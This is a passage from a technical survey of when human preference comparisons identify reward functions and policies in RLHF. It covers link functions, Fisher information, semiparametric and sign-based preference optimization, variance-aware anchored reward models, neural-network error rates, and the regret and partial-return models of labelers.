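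$$\mathcal{I}(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_i w(\theta^\top z_i)\,z_iz_i^\top,\qquad w(t)=\frac{F'(t)^2}{F(t)\,(1-F(t))}.$$

For the logistic curve, $F'=F(1-F)$, so $w$ is the slope $F'$. For other links, the curvature of the log-likelihood depends partly on which option won, and the information matrix is the average of that curvature over the possible outcomes.

Wherever the link is flat, $w$ is zero. For example, the tests in *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) use a linear link, where the probability is one half plus a constant $\gamma$ times the reward difference, cut off at 0 and 1. Once the difference exceeds $1/(2\gamma)$, the better response always wins. Even unlimited comparisons of such a pair show only that the difference is at least that large, and the pair adds nothing to the information matrix. The weights can therefore remain undetermined even when the difference vectors span the feature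 space. This problem cannot be detected from $\Sigma$, because the unknown rewards determine which pairs fall where the link is flat.

A link can also be nearly flat in the middle. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, runs simulations with

$$F_s(u)=\tfrac12\sigma\big(4(u-s)\big)+\tfrac12\sigma\big(4(u+s)\big).$$

Choices would follow this curve if half the labelers gave a bonus of $s$ to the response on the left and half to the one on the right. The slope at zero is 1 when $s=0$ and about 0.01 when $s=1.5$. Information depends on the square of the slope, so a comparison between equally good responses carries about 10,000 times less information at $s=1.5$ than at $s=0$. At $s=1.5$, the weight $w$ is 0.0004 for equally good responses and 1.3 for responses that differ by 1.5 in reward. A developer who compared equally good responses, which makes sense under the logistic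 link, would waste nearly every label here.

Some guarantees depend heavily on the flattest part of the link. *Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that collect comparisons as they learn. For generalized linear models, it bounds the eluder dimension, roughly the number of comparisons that can still surprise the learner, by a quantity proportional to $d\,\rho^2$ up to logarithms. The ratio $\rho$ is the link's steepest slope divided by its flattest over all permitted weights. With a logistic link and rewards between $-5$ and $5$, $\rho$ can reach 5,500, so its square is about 30 million. If the link has a flat stretch, $\rho$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

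### The scale of the reward is lost

When the link $F$ is unknown, multiplying every reward by a positive number $a$ and replacing $F(u)$ with $F(u/a)$ leaves every choice probability unchanged. For example, a 73% preference may reflect a reward difference of 1 under the logistic link, or a difference of 10 under a logistic link stretched tenfold. Comparisons can therefore determine the reward at most up to a positive multiple and a shift $f(x)$ for each prompt.

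The scale of the reward does not affect best-of-$N$ selection, but it does affect the penalised objective, where doubling the reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. A developer who fixes $\beta$ in advance without knowing the scale therefore cannot know how far the policy will move. Setting a limit on the divergence from the starting model instead avoids this problem, because $r$ and $ar$ then lead to the same optimal policy for any $a > 0$. Kallus defines the target policy with such a limit.

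The data may leave more than the scale of the rewards undetermined. Suppose labelers prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 70% of the time and A to C 80% of the time. If we set the reward difference between A and B to 1, the difference between B and C could be 1.1 or 100, because an increasing link can fit all three probabilities in either case. We learn only that the second difference is larger than the first.

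### What the classical econometric results required

If two pairs of options have equal choice probabilities, they have equal reward differences under any strictly increasing link that all pairs share. For example, when the reward is linear in features A and B, suppose an option with one extra unit of A is chosen over an otherwise identical option exactly as often as one with three extra units of B. Then A's weight is three times B's.

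Finding such a match requires B to vary finely and over a wide enough range. If each feature always differs between the two options by one unit or not at all, weights of $(3,1)$ and $(5,1)$ put the difference vectors in the same order, and a suitable link fits the choices under either. The classical results on binary choice therefore assume a linear reward, features that are not redundant, and at least one relevant feature that varies continuously over a wide range. They also fix the scale by convention, for example by setting one weight to 1.

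Econometricians differed in how much they assumed about the link. Manski (1975) assumed only that the better option wins more than half the time, so the link can vary from pair to pair, for instance because labelers pay more attention to some pairs. His maximum score estimator picks the weights that predict the most choices correctly. Only pairs with a win probability near 50% help locate the boundary between winning and losing. The error therefore shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes eight times as much data.

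Cosslett (1983) assumed a single unknown link for all choices. For each candidate set of weights, his method finds the best-fitting increasing link, then picks the weights with the highest likelihood. Klein and Spady (1993) replaced the best-fitting increasing link with a smooth regression of the choices on the predicted reward difference. As Kallus recounts, their estimator attains the efficiency bound Cosslett had derived. Its error shrinks at the usual square-root rate, so halving the error takes four times as much data.

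*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) applies a similar idea to player ratings. It alternates between updating the ratings with gradient steps and fitting the link with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting increasing function. This can reduce misspecification, but the 60–70–80 example shows that the ratings of a small set of players need not be unique.

### How much three responses reveal about the link

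The reward gap between responses A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, so comparisons among three responses can test a proposed link between reward and choice. Suppose A beats B and B beats C at the same rate. If the link is strictly increasing, those two gaps are equal, and the gap between A and C is twice as large as either. The proposed link then implies a rate at which A should beat C, which can be compared with the observed rate.

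| Rate for A over B and B over C | A over C, logistic link | A over C, normal link |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.692 | 0.694 |
| 0.9 | 0.988 | 0.995 |

Even if the 0.6 were known exactly, telling the two links apart at two standard errors would take about 380,000 comparisons of A with C. If the 0.6 were 0.9 instead, it would take about 1,000. Triples therefore help identify the link mainly when preferences are strong. When preferences are weak, the usual links are almost straight lines, so choosing the wrong one does little harm.

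Assuming the wrong link can reverse a decision when some preferences are strong. Suppose a change to a system slightly improves ten answers, so that labelers prefer each new version 60% of the time, but makes an eleventh much worse, so that they prefer the old version 99% of the time. Under the logistic link, the reward gap behind a 99% preference is 11.3 times the gap behind a 60% preference, so the one loss outweighs the ten gains and the average reward falls. The ratio is only 9.2 under the normal link, so the average reward rises.

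The wrong link also makes the fitted reward depend on which pairs the labelers saw. If the true link is normal and labelers prefer A to B at a rate of 0.9, B to C at 0.9, and A to C at 0.995, a logistic model converts these rates to reward gaps of 2.2, 2.2 and 5.3. The first two gaps add up to only 4.4, so no set of rewards fits all three rates, and the maximum likelihood estimate depends on how often labelers compared each pair.

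### Kallus's single-index reduction

Kallus looks for the best policy within a divergence budget without first estimating the reward or assuming a link. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best policy $\pi^\star$ is still proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, except that the budget now determines $\beta$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,h(x,y)+\lambda(x),\qquad h(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi^\star(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

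The shift $\lambda(x)$ cancels in every comparison, so the choice probability is

$$P(y_1\text{ chosen over }y_2\mid x)=\Psi\big(h(x,y_1)-h(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \Psi(t)=F(\beta t).$$

Since $F$ is unknown anyway, the unknown $\beta$ can be part of $\Psi$. Direct preference optimization uses the same rearrangement but sets the link to the logistic curve.

This is a single-index model, in which the prompt and both responses affect the choice only through one number, the index $h(x,y_1)-h(x,y_2)$. Each candidate policy implies its own index. If the candidates include the best policy, one of these indices fits the choices with some increasing $\Psi$. After learning the index up to scale, the developer adjusts the temperature until the policy meets the budget. Kallus proves that the resulting policy error is at most a constant times the error in $h$, after the best rescaling and the best shift for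 each prompt.

### Coverage and triples

The argument requires comparisons that cover the starting model's responses. If $P(y_1,y_2\mid x)$ is the probability that a pair enters the data, the ratio

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}{P(y_1,y_2\mid x)}$$

must stay below some finite limit for all pairs that the starting model can produce. If developers draw both responses independently from the starting model, the ratio is always 1. Kallus concludes that coverage is then no concern.

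That conclusion depends on other parts of the set-up. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Kallus's regularity conditions also limit the factor by which any candidate policy may raise or lower a response's probability. The theorem weights errors by the starting model's probabilities, so a serious error on a rare response adds little to the total. If the starting model writes a 500-word answer once in a million times, the coverage ratio is still 1, but a dataset of 5,000 comparisons would almost certainly contain no such answer.

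Coverage alone does not identify the policy, because an unknown link might hide a bend in the index. Suppose a candidate index $t$ fits unlimited data as well as the true index $t^\star$. Then $t^\star=m(t)$ for some nondecreasing function $m$. Take three responses to one prompt and write $u=t(y_1,y_2)$ and $v=t(y_2,y_3)$. Both indices are differences, so both add up across the three responses, and

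$$m(u+v)=m(u)+m(v).$$

This is Cauchy's functional equation. Repeated addition gives $m(ku)=k\,m(u)$ for whole numbers $k$, and hence for fractions. Since $m$ is nondecreasing, its values between the fractions must lie on the same line, so $m(u)=au$ for some $a\ge0$. The candidate then agrees with the true index up to scale, and the divergence budget determines the scale.

The proof works only if the data contain enough triples. For every candidate, every $u$ in the range of its index and every small enough $v$ that keeps $u+v$ in range, there must be a prompt with three responses whose pairs have index values $u$, $v$ and $u+v$, and the sampling must be able to produce all three pairs. A single triple, such as the 60–70–80 example, is not enough. With only two responses per prompt, we would learn only that $m(-u)=-m(u)$. A dataset that records one pair per prompt can still meet the condition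 if any of the three pairs could have been drawn. In finite samples, the evidence about triples then depends on the assumption that a policy treats similar prompts alike.

### Learning the policy without knowing the link

Kallus develops three methods that each adapt an older estimator to flexible policies. The first, profiled SPO (PSPO), adapts Cosslett's. For each policy, it sorts the comparisons by their index and fits the increasing link that makes the observed choices most probable. In practice, it alternates this step with gradient updates of the policy. Kallus proves that PSPO converges to the best policy but gives no rate of convergence. The loss surface is also rough because the link changes with the policy.

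Orthogonalized SPO, or OSPO, follows Klein and Spady and estimates the link by smoothing the choices over nearby index values. It is called orthogonalized because small errors in the estimated link affect the policy only through products of errors, so a moderately good estimate is enough. Reversing the sign of the index leaves the objective unchanged, so the method could return a policy that favors the worst responses. Kallus corrects the sign afterwards by checking whether the index correlates positively with the choices.

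Ranking SPO, or RSPO, needs no estimate of the link. It takes a comparison that the first response won and another that the first response lost, and tries to give the won comparison the higher index. This uses evidence from the whole range of the link, while maximum score uses only the point where preferences change sign. For complex policy classes, however, RSPO has a slower convergence guarantee than OSPO. In one case Kallus works out, the error bound shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$ for OSPO and as $n^{-1/12}$ for RSPO, up to logarithms. Halving the bound takes about 16 times as much data with OSPO and about 4,000 times as much with RSPO. The theorem also does not apply directly to the practical version of RSPO, which replaces the exact ranking objective with a smooth logistic loss.

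Kallus tested the methods on simulated choices, using the link $F_s$ with $s$ from 0 to 1.5. Each of 1,000 runs trained a small network on 1,000 comparisons, with a divergence budget of 0.2. Each context was described by 20 numbers and had ten possible responses. All methods did well at $s=0$, where the logistic link is correct. As $s$ grew, direct preference optimization and RSPO both got worse, though RSPO declined somewhat less at small shifts. PSPO was weaker at $s=0$ but stayed roughly level, and OSPO gave the highest reward throughout.

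A second test used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and two responses to each of 5,000 prompts. A larger reward model supplied the true rewards, and a version of $F_s$ without the factor of 4 generated the choices. Direct preference optimization again did worse as the link moved away from the logistic curve, but this time RSPO was the most stable of the new methods, while OSPO and PSPO were noisy. The evidence is thin because the test had four runs of 25 parameter updates each, with the policies evaluated on 64 prompts from the training set, and Kallus advises reading the results qualitatively. Kallus also chose the departure from the logistic link in both tests, so the results don't show how far real labelers depart from it.

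### Using only the sign of a preference

Zhang and Ying's algorithm, Sign-SZPO, improves a policy without learning the link or the reward. It is for agents that act over many steps and can keep collecting comparisons. In each round it shifts the policy's parameters by a small random vector and samples behaviour from the old and new policies, and labelers say which they prefer. If the majority favours the new policy, the algorithm moves the parameters in the direction of the random vector. Otherwise it moves them the opposite way, so that on average the steps go in a direction that increases expected reward.

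The link must be increasing and smooth, have a positive slope at zero, and treat the two options symmetrically. Kallus's methods learn an entire index from a fixed dataset, whereas Sign-SZPO learns one direction at a time from fresh comparisons. Those comparisons always involve the current policy, so the algorithm doesn't require old data that cover the final policy, but it does require labelers throughout training.

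A majority vote can favour a policy with a lower average reward, even if the logistic link is correct. For example, a change might slightly improve ten answers, so that each wins 60% of comparisons with the old version, and spoil an eleventh, which then wins only 1%. The new policy wins $(10\times0.6+0.01)/11$, or 55%, of comparisons between single answers, so a majority would adopt the change although it lowers the average reward.

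To prevent this, Zhang and Ying let labelers compare batches of $D$ trajectories and assume that the choice depends on the average reward of each batch. The smallest policy difference that the vote can reliably detect shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt D$. They concede that people may not be able to judge the average of a large batch.

Their theorem covers convergence to a stationary policy, which is one that no small change of parameters improves to first order. With $N$ pairs of batches per round, the voting error in the bound is proportional to $1/(\sqrt{F'(0)}\,N^{1/4})$. For Kallus's link, keeping this term the same at $s=1.5$ as at $s=0$ would take about 10,000 times as many votes. The information at zero falls by the same factor.

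Zhang and Ying tested the algorithm on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with one pair of trajectories per round. They simulated the preferences with a logistic or a linear link. The table gives the average final return over 50 runs.

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
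| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Online direct preference optimization | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |

ZPG is the closest comparison to Sign-SZPO because it also tries random changes. However, it estimates how much better each change is by assuming a logistic link. When the true link was linear, ZPG's return fell by 388 and 248, while Sign-SZPO's fell by 47 and 49. Misspecification probably explains much of the gap, but changing the link also changes the noise in the preferences. The evolution strategy's return fell by 415 on Hopper, even though it assumes no link.

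### Rewards with their own variance

Even if we know the shape of the link, its scale may differ from one response to another. Some jokes delight half the labelers and annoy the rest, while a bland answer gets much the same reaction from everyone. A Gaussian reward model represents this by giving each response a mean reward $r$ and a standard deviation $s$. With $\Phi$ for the normal distribution function,

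$$P(y_1\text{ chosen over }y_2\mid x)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right).$$

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that comparisons cannot identify both the mean and standard deviation functions. As usual, adding a constant to all the means changes no choice probability, but neither does multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number. An 84% preference may reflect a gap between means of 1 with a combined standard deviation of 1, or a gap of 10 with a combined standard deviation of 10.

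Because labelers compare only responses to the same prompt, the multiplier can differ from prompt to prompt. This is a more serious problem than not knowing a single overall scale, because a policy with a limited divergence budget should use more of it on prompts where the rewards differ more, and the choices do not determine which prompts those are.

The rest is also hard to learn. Without shared features, $k$ responses to a prompt have $2k-2$ unknowns after we fix the shift and the multiplier, while comparisons give $k(k-1)/2$ probabilities. Three responses give three equations for four unknowns, so we need at least four responses, and labelers would have to compare every pair many times.

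### Two anchor questions

Fang and colleagues restore identification by adding questions about single responses. Is this response better than a low standard $\tau_1$? Is it better than a higher standard $\tau_2$? If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities of a yes, then

$$q_k=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r-\tau_k}{s}\right),\qquad k=1,2.$$

Writing $\zeta_k=\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$ turns these into two linear equations with the solution

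$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{\zeta_1-\zeta_2},\qquad r=\tau_1+s\,\zeta_1.$$

Say the low standard is 0 and the high standard is 1. If 84% of judgments put a response above the low standard and 50% put it above the high one, the response's mean and standard deviation are both about 1. If 69% put it above the low standard and 50% above the high one, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is about 2.

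The two standards supply the units that comparisons lack, so they must mean the same thing for every prompt. The standards alone identify the mean and spread, and comparisons add precision. The normal curve remains an assumption, and the two probabilities for each response can't be used to test it because estimating the mean and spread uses both.

Fang and colleagues also prove a convergence rate for smooth reward functions, $n^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$, where $n$ is the size of the smaller dataset, $\alpha$ measures smoothness and $d$ is the number of features. For 4,096 features and $\alpha=2$, the exponent is $-2/4{,}100$, so the guarantee is of little practical use without further structure.

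AI systems supplied the anchor answers in the experiments. An external reward model or a language model scored each response, and cut-offs in the score distribution served as the two standards. The estimated spread may therefore reflect how hard the scores are to predict rather than how much people disagree.

When trained on the HelpSteer3 preference data with Llama-3.2-3B as the base, the best anchored model reached 83.8% accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 79.4% for the Bradley–Terry model and 78.7% for the Gaussian model without anchors. But after training on another dataset, MultiPref, the same anchored method scored 58.2% on a second benchmark of human preferences, slightly below Bradley–Terry's 59.3%.

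The anchored models also did better when Fang and colleagues used them for selecting responses or for training. Ranking responses by a low quantile of the reward, which penalises spread, improved selection further. But the baselines learned only from preferences, while the anchored models also had scores from strong external systems. The experiments therefore do not show how much of the improvement came from identifying the variance and how much came from the extra supervision.

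## Nonlinear reward functions and what comparisons determine

Most reward models in use are neural networks, whose reward is a nonlinear function of the parameters. Suppose again that the link is known, say logistic, but the reward need not be linear in the parameters. Comparisons may then determine the reward function but not its parameters, and how informative a comparison is depends on the parameters we want to estimate.

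### Parameters and functions

Let the reward be $r = a\,b\,x$, where $x$ is a single feature and $a$ and $b$ are unknown. If the first response's feature value exceeds the second's by $z$, the first wins with probability $\sigma(abz)$. Setting $(a,b)$ to $(2,3)$, $(1,6)$ or $(-2,-3)$ gives the same probabilities, so the choices determine only the product $ab$. We can compute any reward from this product, so the reward function is identifiable even though $a$ and $b$ are not.

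The gradient of the reward difference with respect to $(a,b)$ is $z\,(b,a)$, and the information matrix is

$$\mathcal I(a,b)=\Big[\frac1n\sum_i\sigma'(abz_i)\,z_i^2\Big]\begin{pmatrix}b^2&ab\\ab&a^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix has determinant zero and rank one. (Labelers who ignore some features can produce a rank-one matrix for a different reason.) The null direction is $(a,-b)$, which raises one parameter by a small percentage and lowers the other by the same percentage. To first order, this change doesn't affect the predicted preference between any two responses, whereas moving along a null direction in a linear model usually affects it for some pair.

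The test from the linear case for a harmful null direction also applies here, with gradients in place of features. A small step in a null direction is harmless if it also leaves the reward differences we care about unchanged. For two target responses that differ by $c$, the gradient of their reward difference is $c\,(b,a)$, a multiple of the gradients in the data, so the step is harmless. The test can fail where the gradients vanish. At $a=b=0$ the whole matrix is zero, yet we can estimate $ab=0$ from the comparisons as precisely as any other small value of the product.

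Neural networks have this redundancy in many places. A common unit, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling a ReLU's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the reward unchanged, as does swapping two units in the same layer along with their weights. No set of comparisons can therefore identify the network's weights, but there is no need to identify them.

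### When information depends on the unknown

Now suppose labelers are indifferent to length up to some threshold $t$ and like extra words beyond it:

$$r=\max(0,\,x-t),$$

with $x$ and $t$ in hundreds of words. Unlike the bend at 100 words in the linear model, this one has an unknown location.

If both responses are shorter than the threshold $t$, both rewards are zero, and a small change in $t$ doesn't affect them. If both are longer, the reward difference is $x_1-x_2$, which doesn't depend on $t$. A comparison therefore provides local information about $t$ only when one response is shorter than $t$ and the other is longer.

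Suppose we compare a 150-word answer with a 50-word answer 1,000 times. If the threshold is 100 words, the longer answer wins 62% of the time, and the standard error of the estimated threshold is about 6.5 words. If the threshold is 200 words, the information is zero, because every threshold above 150 predicts an even split. We could still conclude that $t$ is probably above 140 words, since an even split is unlikely under a low threshold. The information matrix doesn't reflect this because it describes only how well the data separate a parameter value from values very close to it.

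Developers therefore have to guess $t$ before they can evaluate an unlabeled dataset, whereas in the linear model they could use $\Sigma$. A sensible design would start with pairs spread over many lengths and then concentrate on pairs that straddle the current estimate of $t$.

### An error bound that does not vanish

Zhu and colleagues extend their error bound to nonlinear rewards. Let $\alpha_0$ limit the size of the reward, $\alpha_1$ the length of its gradient in the parameters, and $\alpha_2$ the size of its matrix of second derivatives. The matrix $\Sigma$ now consists of gradients of reward differences, taken at the true parameters. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

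$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^\star\|_{\Sigma_\lambda}\le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2n}+\Big(\lambda+\frac{\alpha_2}{\gamma}+\alpha_1\alpha_2B\Big)B^2},$$

where $\gamma$ is the flattest slope of the logistic curve, as before, with $\alpha_0$ in place of $LB$. A linear reward has $\alpha_2=0$, which gives back the earlier bound. For any other reward, the terms with $\alpha_2$ stay the same however large $n$ becomes. In 2023 Zhu and colleagues left open how to obtain a bound that vanishes.

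The reward $abx$ shows that no such bound can hold under these assumptions alone. The parameters $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$ and $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ both give the reward $-x/4$, and both satisfy the theorem's conditions, including the requirement that they sum to zero. If the first pair is the true one and the fit returns the second, the error measured by $\Sigma$ equals the root-mean-square of $z$, even with unlimited data.

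For a smooth model of fixed size, classical large-sample theory gives a parameter error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ if the parameters are identifiable and the information matrix is invertible. Neural networks do not meet these two conditions, so for them it makes more sense to bound the error in the reward function.

### What a known link identifies by itself

Suppose we assume nothing about the form of the reward. A strictly increasing link has an inverse, so each choice probability reveals a reward difference:

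$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=F^{-1}\big(P(y_1\text{ chosen over }y_2\mid x)\big).$$

Reward differences add up along a path of compared pairs, as in a tournament. The choices therefore determine the reward difference between two responses to a prompt if and only if such a path connects them.

If the link is known, comparisons among three responses can also test the model. Under the logistic link, labelers who prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time should prefer A to C 78% of the time. If the 80% in the earlier example were exact, either the link would be wrong or no reward function would explain the choices.

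Estimates of reward differences are less precise over longer paths. When two responses are about equally good, 100 comparisons estimate their reward difference with a standard error of 0.2. Across a chain of ten such pairs, the standard error grows to 0.63.

All this concerns a single prompt that labelers judge many times. Real datasets seldom repeat a prompt, so we need an assumption that lets us use comparisons on one prompt to estimate rewards on another. The linear model assumes that all prompts share the same weights. Smoothness, the assumption that similar prompts give similar rewards, is weaker, but it helps little with responses unlike any that labelers compared.

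### Rates for deep networks

In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) assume smoothness and prove an error bound that does vanish. They describe each prompt by $d$ numbers between 0 and 1 and give all prompts the same finite list of responses. The link is known, and their framework also allows ties. For each response, the reward is a function of the prompt with smoothness $\beta$, roughly the number of bounded derivatives it has. The rewards at each prompt sum to zero, which removes the free constant.

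The estimate is the ReLU network that maximises the likelihood. A small network cannot represent the reward well and a large one fits noise, so the theorem lets the depth grow with the number of comparisons $N$, roughly as $\sqrt N$ when $d$ is large. With high probability, the squared error of the reward, averaged over prompts, is then at most a constant times

$$(\log N)^2\,N^{-\beta/(d+2\beta)},$$

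plus a smaller term of order $1/\sqrt N$.

The bound shrinks faster when the reward is smoother and more slowly when the input has more dimensions. With $\beta=2$ and $d=10$ the exponent is $-1/7$, so halving the bound takes 128 times as much data, ignoring logarithms. With 4,096 features the exponent is about $-1/2{,}050$, and the bound is as uninformative as the one Fang and colleagues proved for rewards with their own variance. The bound is probably loose, because the best possible exponent for ordinary regression with equally smooth functions is twice as large.

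### The margin condition

A policy that always picks the highest-scoring response can tolerate errors in the reward wherever the best response is far ahead of the others. Luo and colleagues express this as a margin condition. Let $y^\star$ be the best response to prompt $x$. For every rival $y'$ and every $t$ between 0 and 1/2,

$$P_x\Big(P(y^\star\text{ chosen over }y'\mid x)-\tfrac12\le t\Big)\le c\,t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}.$$

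The left side is the share of prompts on which the choice is close. With $\alpha=1/2$, halving $t$ halves the upper bound on this share. A larger $\alpha$ makes close choices rarer.

Luo and colleagues prove that, under the margin condition, the policy's loss is at most a constant times the reward's squared error raised to the power $1/(3-2\alpha)$. Without the condition, the power is 1/3.

A short argument improves both powers. If the policy picks $\hat y$ over $y^\star$, the fitted reward of $\hat y$ is at least as high as that of $y^\star$, so the loss at that prompt is at most the sum of the errors on the two responses. Averaging over prompts gives a power of 1/2 without the margin condition. Under the margin condition, for a cut-off $\eta$, losses below $\eta$ occur only on prompts where another response has nearly the same reward as $y^\star$, and contribute at most a multiple of $\eta^{1/(1-\alpha)}$.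 Losses above $\eta$ contribute at most a multiple of the squared error divided by $\eta$. Choosing $\eta$ to balance these two bounds gives a power of $1/(2-\alpha)$.

The table shows how much more data it takes to halve the bound on the policy's loss when $\beta=2$ and $d=10$.

| Margin condition | Published power | Data to halve the loss | Power from the short argument | Data to halve the loss |
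|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 2.1 million times | 1/2 | 16,000 times |
| $\alpha=1/2$ | 1/2 | 16,000 times | 2/3 | 1,400 times |
| $\alpha$ close to 1 | 1 | 128 times | 1 | 128 times |

Clear preferences help, but less than the published comparison suggests. They also don't make the reward itself easier to estimate. The constant in the bound grows as the link function gets flatter, and the logistic curve is flat where reward gaps are large.

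Luo and colleagues suggest that developers may need to filter ambiguous samples from the training data. Filtering may reduce label noise, but it cannot make the margin condition true. The condition concerns the prompts that the policy will face, and removing training samples does not change how close the comparisons are on those prompts.

### Which pairs the theorem needs

The theorem also requires a well-connected comparison graph. Luo and colleagues pool the comparisons from all prompts, weight each pair of responses by its share of the total, and form the Laplacian matrix of the resulting graph. They assume that its second-smallest eigenvalue stays above some positive number, and the error bound is inversely proportional to that number. For ten responses, the eigenvalue is 0.22 if labelers compare all pairs equally often and 0.011 if they compare only neighbours in a chain, so the chain's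 bound is about 20 times as large.

The proof applies the pooled shares at every prompt. This is valid if the choice of pair does not depend on the prompt, but the set-up allows that dependence. Suppose that labelers compare only A with B on half the prompts, and only B with C on the other half. The pooled graph is connected and its eigenvalue is 0.5, so the assumption holds. But no comparison on the first half of the prompts involves C, so its reward there could be anything. The assumption has to hold at each prompt separately. The setting fits language models even less well, because they have no fixed list of responses that recurs across prompts.

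The experiments are synthetic and use two responses, so they do not test the graph condition. Each prompt consists of ten random numbers, and the reward is a sine function of a weighted sum of their sines. Luo and colleagues trained networks with widths from 4 to 4,096 and depths from 3 to 13 on 16,384 comparisons, repeating each configuration 50 times. The policy's loss fell as the networks grew and rose again for the largest, but a broad range of sizes gave a loss near the minimum.

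In another test, they replaced the true choice probabilities in 10% to 80% of the training comparisons with random values between 40% and 60%. The loss rose with the share of corrupted labels. This supports their claim that clear preferences are valuable, but the test did not vary the margin, since the true reward and the test prompts stayed the same and only the labels got worse.

### Summed reward and regret

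In tasks with many steps, labelers compare clips of behaviour, and a known link is not enough. We must also know which quantity of a clip goes into it. The usual choice is the sum of its rewards, or partial return, while Knox and colleagues favour regret. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

$$V^\star(s_{\text{start}})-\Big[\text{sum of rewards}+V^\star(s_{\text{end}})\Big],$$

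where $V^\star(s)$ is the largest total reward obtainable from state $s$ onwards. The bracket is the best total still possible after following the clip.

Knox and colleagues prove that regret-based choices over all pairs of clips identify the set of optimal policies. A clip has zero regret if all its actions are optimal and positive regret otherwise. The highest-ranked clips are therefore the optimal ones, and together they show which actions are optimal in each state. The argument uses only the ranking, so it holds even if labelers never err.

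The reward itself remains undetermined. Let $\Phi(s)$ be a number assigned to each state, with zero for states where the task ends. If $\Phi(\text{next state})-\Phi(\text{state})$ is added to the reward of every step, the added terms cancel in the regret of every clip, so regret-based choices provide no evidence about $\Phi$. The terms change the sum of rewards by $\Phi(s_{\text{end}})-\Phi(s_{\text{start}})$, so choices based on partial return can reveal them. Adding 1 to the reward of every step does not affect choices based on partial return, but it changes the regrets if it makes delay attractive.

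Preferences based on partial return and on regret also differ when outcomes are random. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action gives a reward of 0, while a risky one gives either $w$ or $-10$ with equal probability. The risky action is better when $w$ exceeds 10. Labelers who always choose the larger partial return rank winning above safety and safety above losing, whether $w$ is 9 or 11, so their choices don't determine which action is better. Labelers who judge by regret evaluate the decision rather than its chance outcome. They rate the two risky outcomes equally, and prefer both to the safe one if $w$ is 11 but the safe one to both if $w$ is 9. Noisy choices based on partial return would also identify the better action if they followed a known logistic link, because their frequencies would determine $w$.

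Under partial return, comparisons also cannot identify the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, when clips are a single step long, as they usually are for language models. The discount factor then has no effect on any choice. Regret avoids this problem, but it assumes that labelers can recognise good decisions and requires a new estimate of $V^\star$ for every candidate reward during training.

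### Steering labelers toward a model

If the analysis needs labelers to follow a particular model, one could try to get them to do so. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a delivery game on a grid, where a player loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching the destination. They taught every participant these rewards so that the interventions would change only how people turned rewards into choices, not the rewards themselves.

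In the first experiment, about 40 people per group labelled 35 to 50 pairs each. One group saw each clip's partial return, another saw its regret, and a control group saw neither. Showing either quantity made people's choices fit the corresponding model better than the control group's choices did. Reward functions fitted to these choices also led to near-optimal behaviour more often, except that partial return only matched the control at the largest sample size. In practice nobody could display these numbers, because computing them requires the reward that the comparisons are used to learn.

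The second experiment trained people to work out either regret or partial return themselves, with ten people per group. Both groups followed their assigned model more closely than the controls did. Training in regret also improved the learned rewards, but training in partial return led to comparatively poor ones, so closer agreement with the assumed model did not guarantee a better reward function.

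In a more realistic test, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people on the delivery game and then collected their choices in a spaceship game with different rewards. Training in partial return carried over to the new game, while training in regret had no significant effect. They suspect fatigue was the reason, and participants trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating and applying the rule. This is a drawback for the regret model, which has the better identification theorem but requires harder mental arithmetic. The easiest intervention, changing only the wording of the question, had significant effects for some models and settings but not for others.

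### Keeping every compatible reward

When more than one reward fits the choices, most methods return an arbitrary one, but some recent work keeps the whole set. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, define the compatible reward set as all rewards that give the correct choice probability for every pair of trajectories. A set of questions is sufficient if the rewards that fit its answers are exactly the compatible ones. Finding a good policy doesn't require identifying the whole compatible set, but doing so allows developers to reuse the reward in another environment.

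Suppose a task has 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps, and each combination of state, action and step has its own reward. If labelers always pick the option with the higher total reward, a developer who fixes the questions in advance needs at least 3,900 of them in the worst case. Choosing each question based on earlier answers lowers this bound to the order of 1,000, because the problem resembles sorting 40 items at each step. Drago and colleagues also prove that asking too few questions can leave an arbitrarily large error.

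Under the logistic link, the same task is a linear model with one indicator feature per combination. The span condition then requires only 195 different pairs, although labelers must judge each pair repeatedly to estimate its choice probability. Drago and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing these pairs, between how much a pair reveals about the reward and how many repetitions it needs. All these counts assume that rewards add up over steps. If each trajectory could have its own unrelated value, all 102 million trajectories would have to appear in at least one question.

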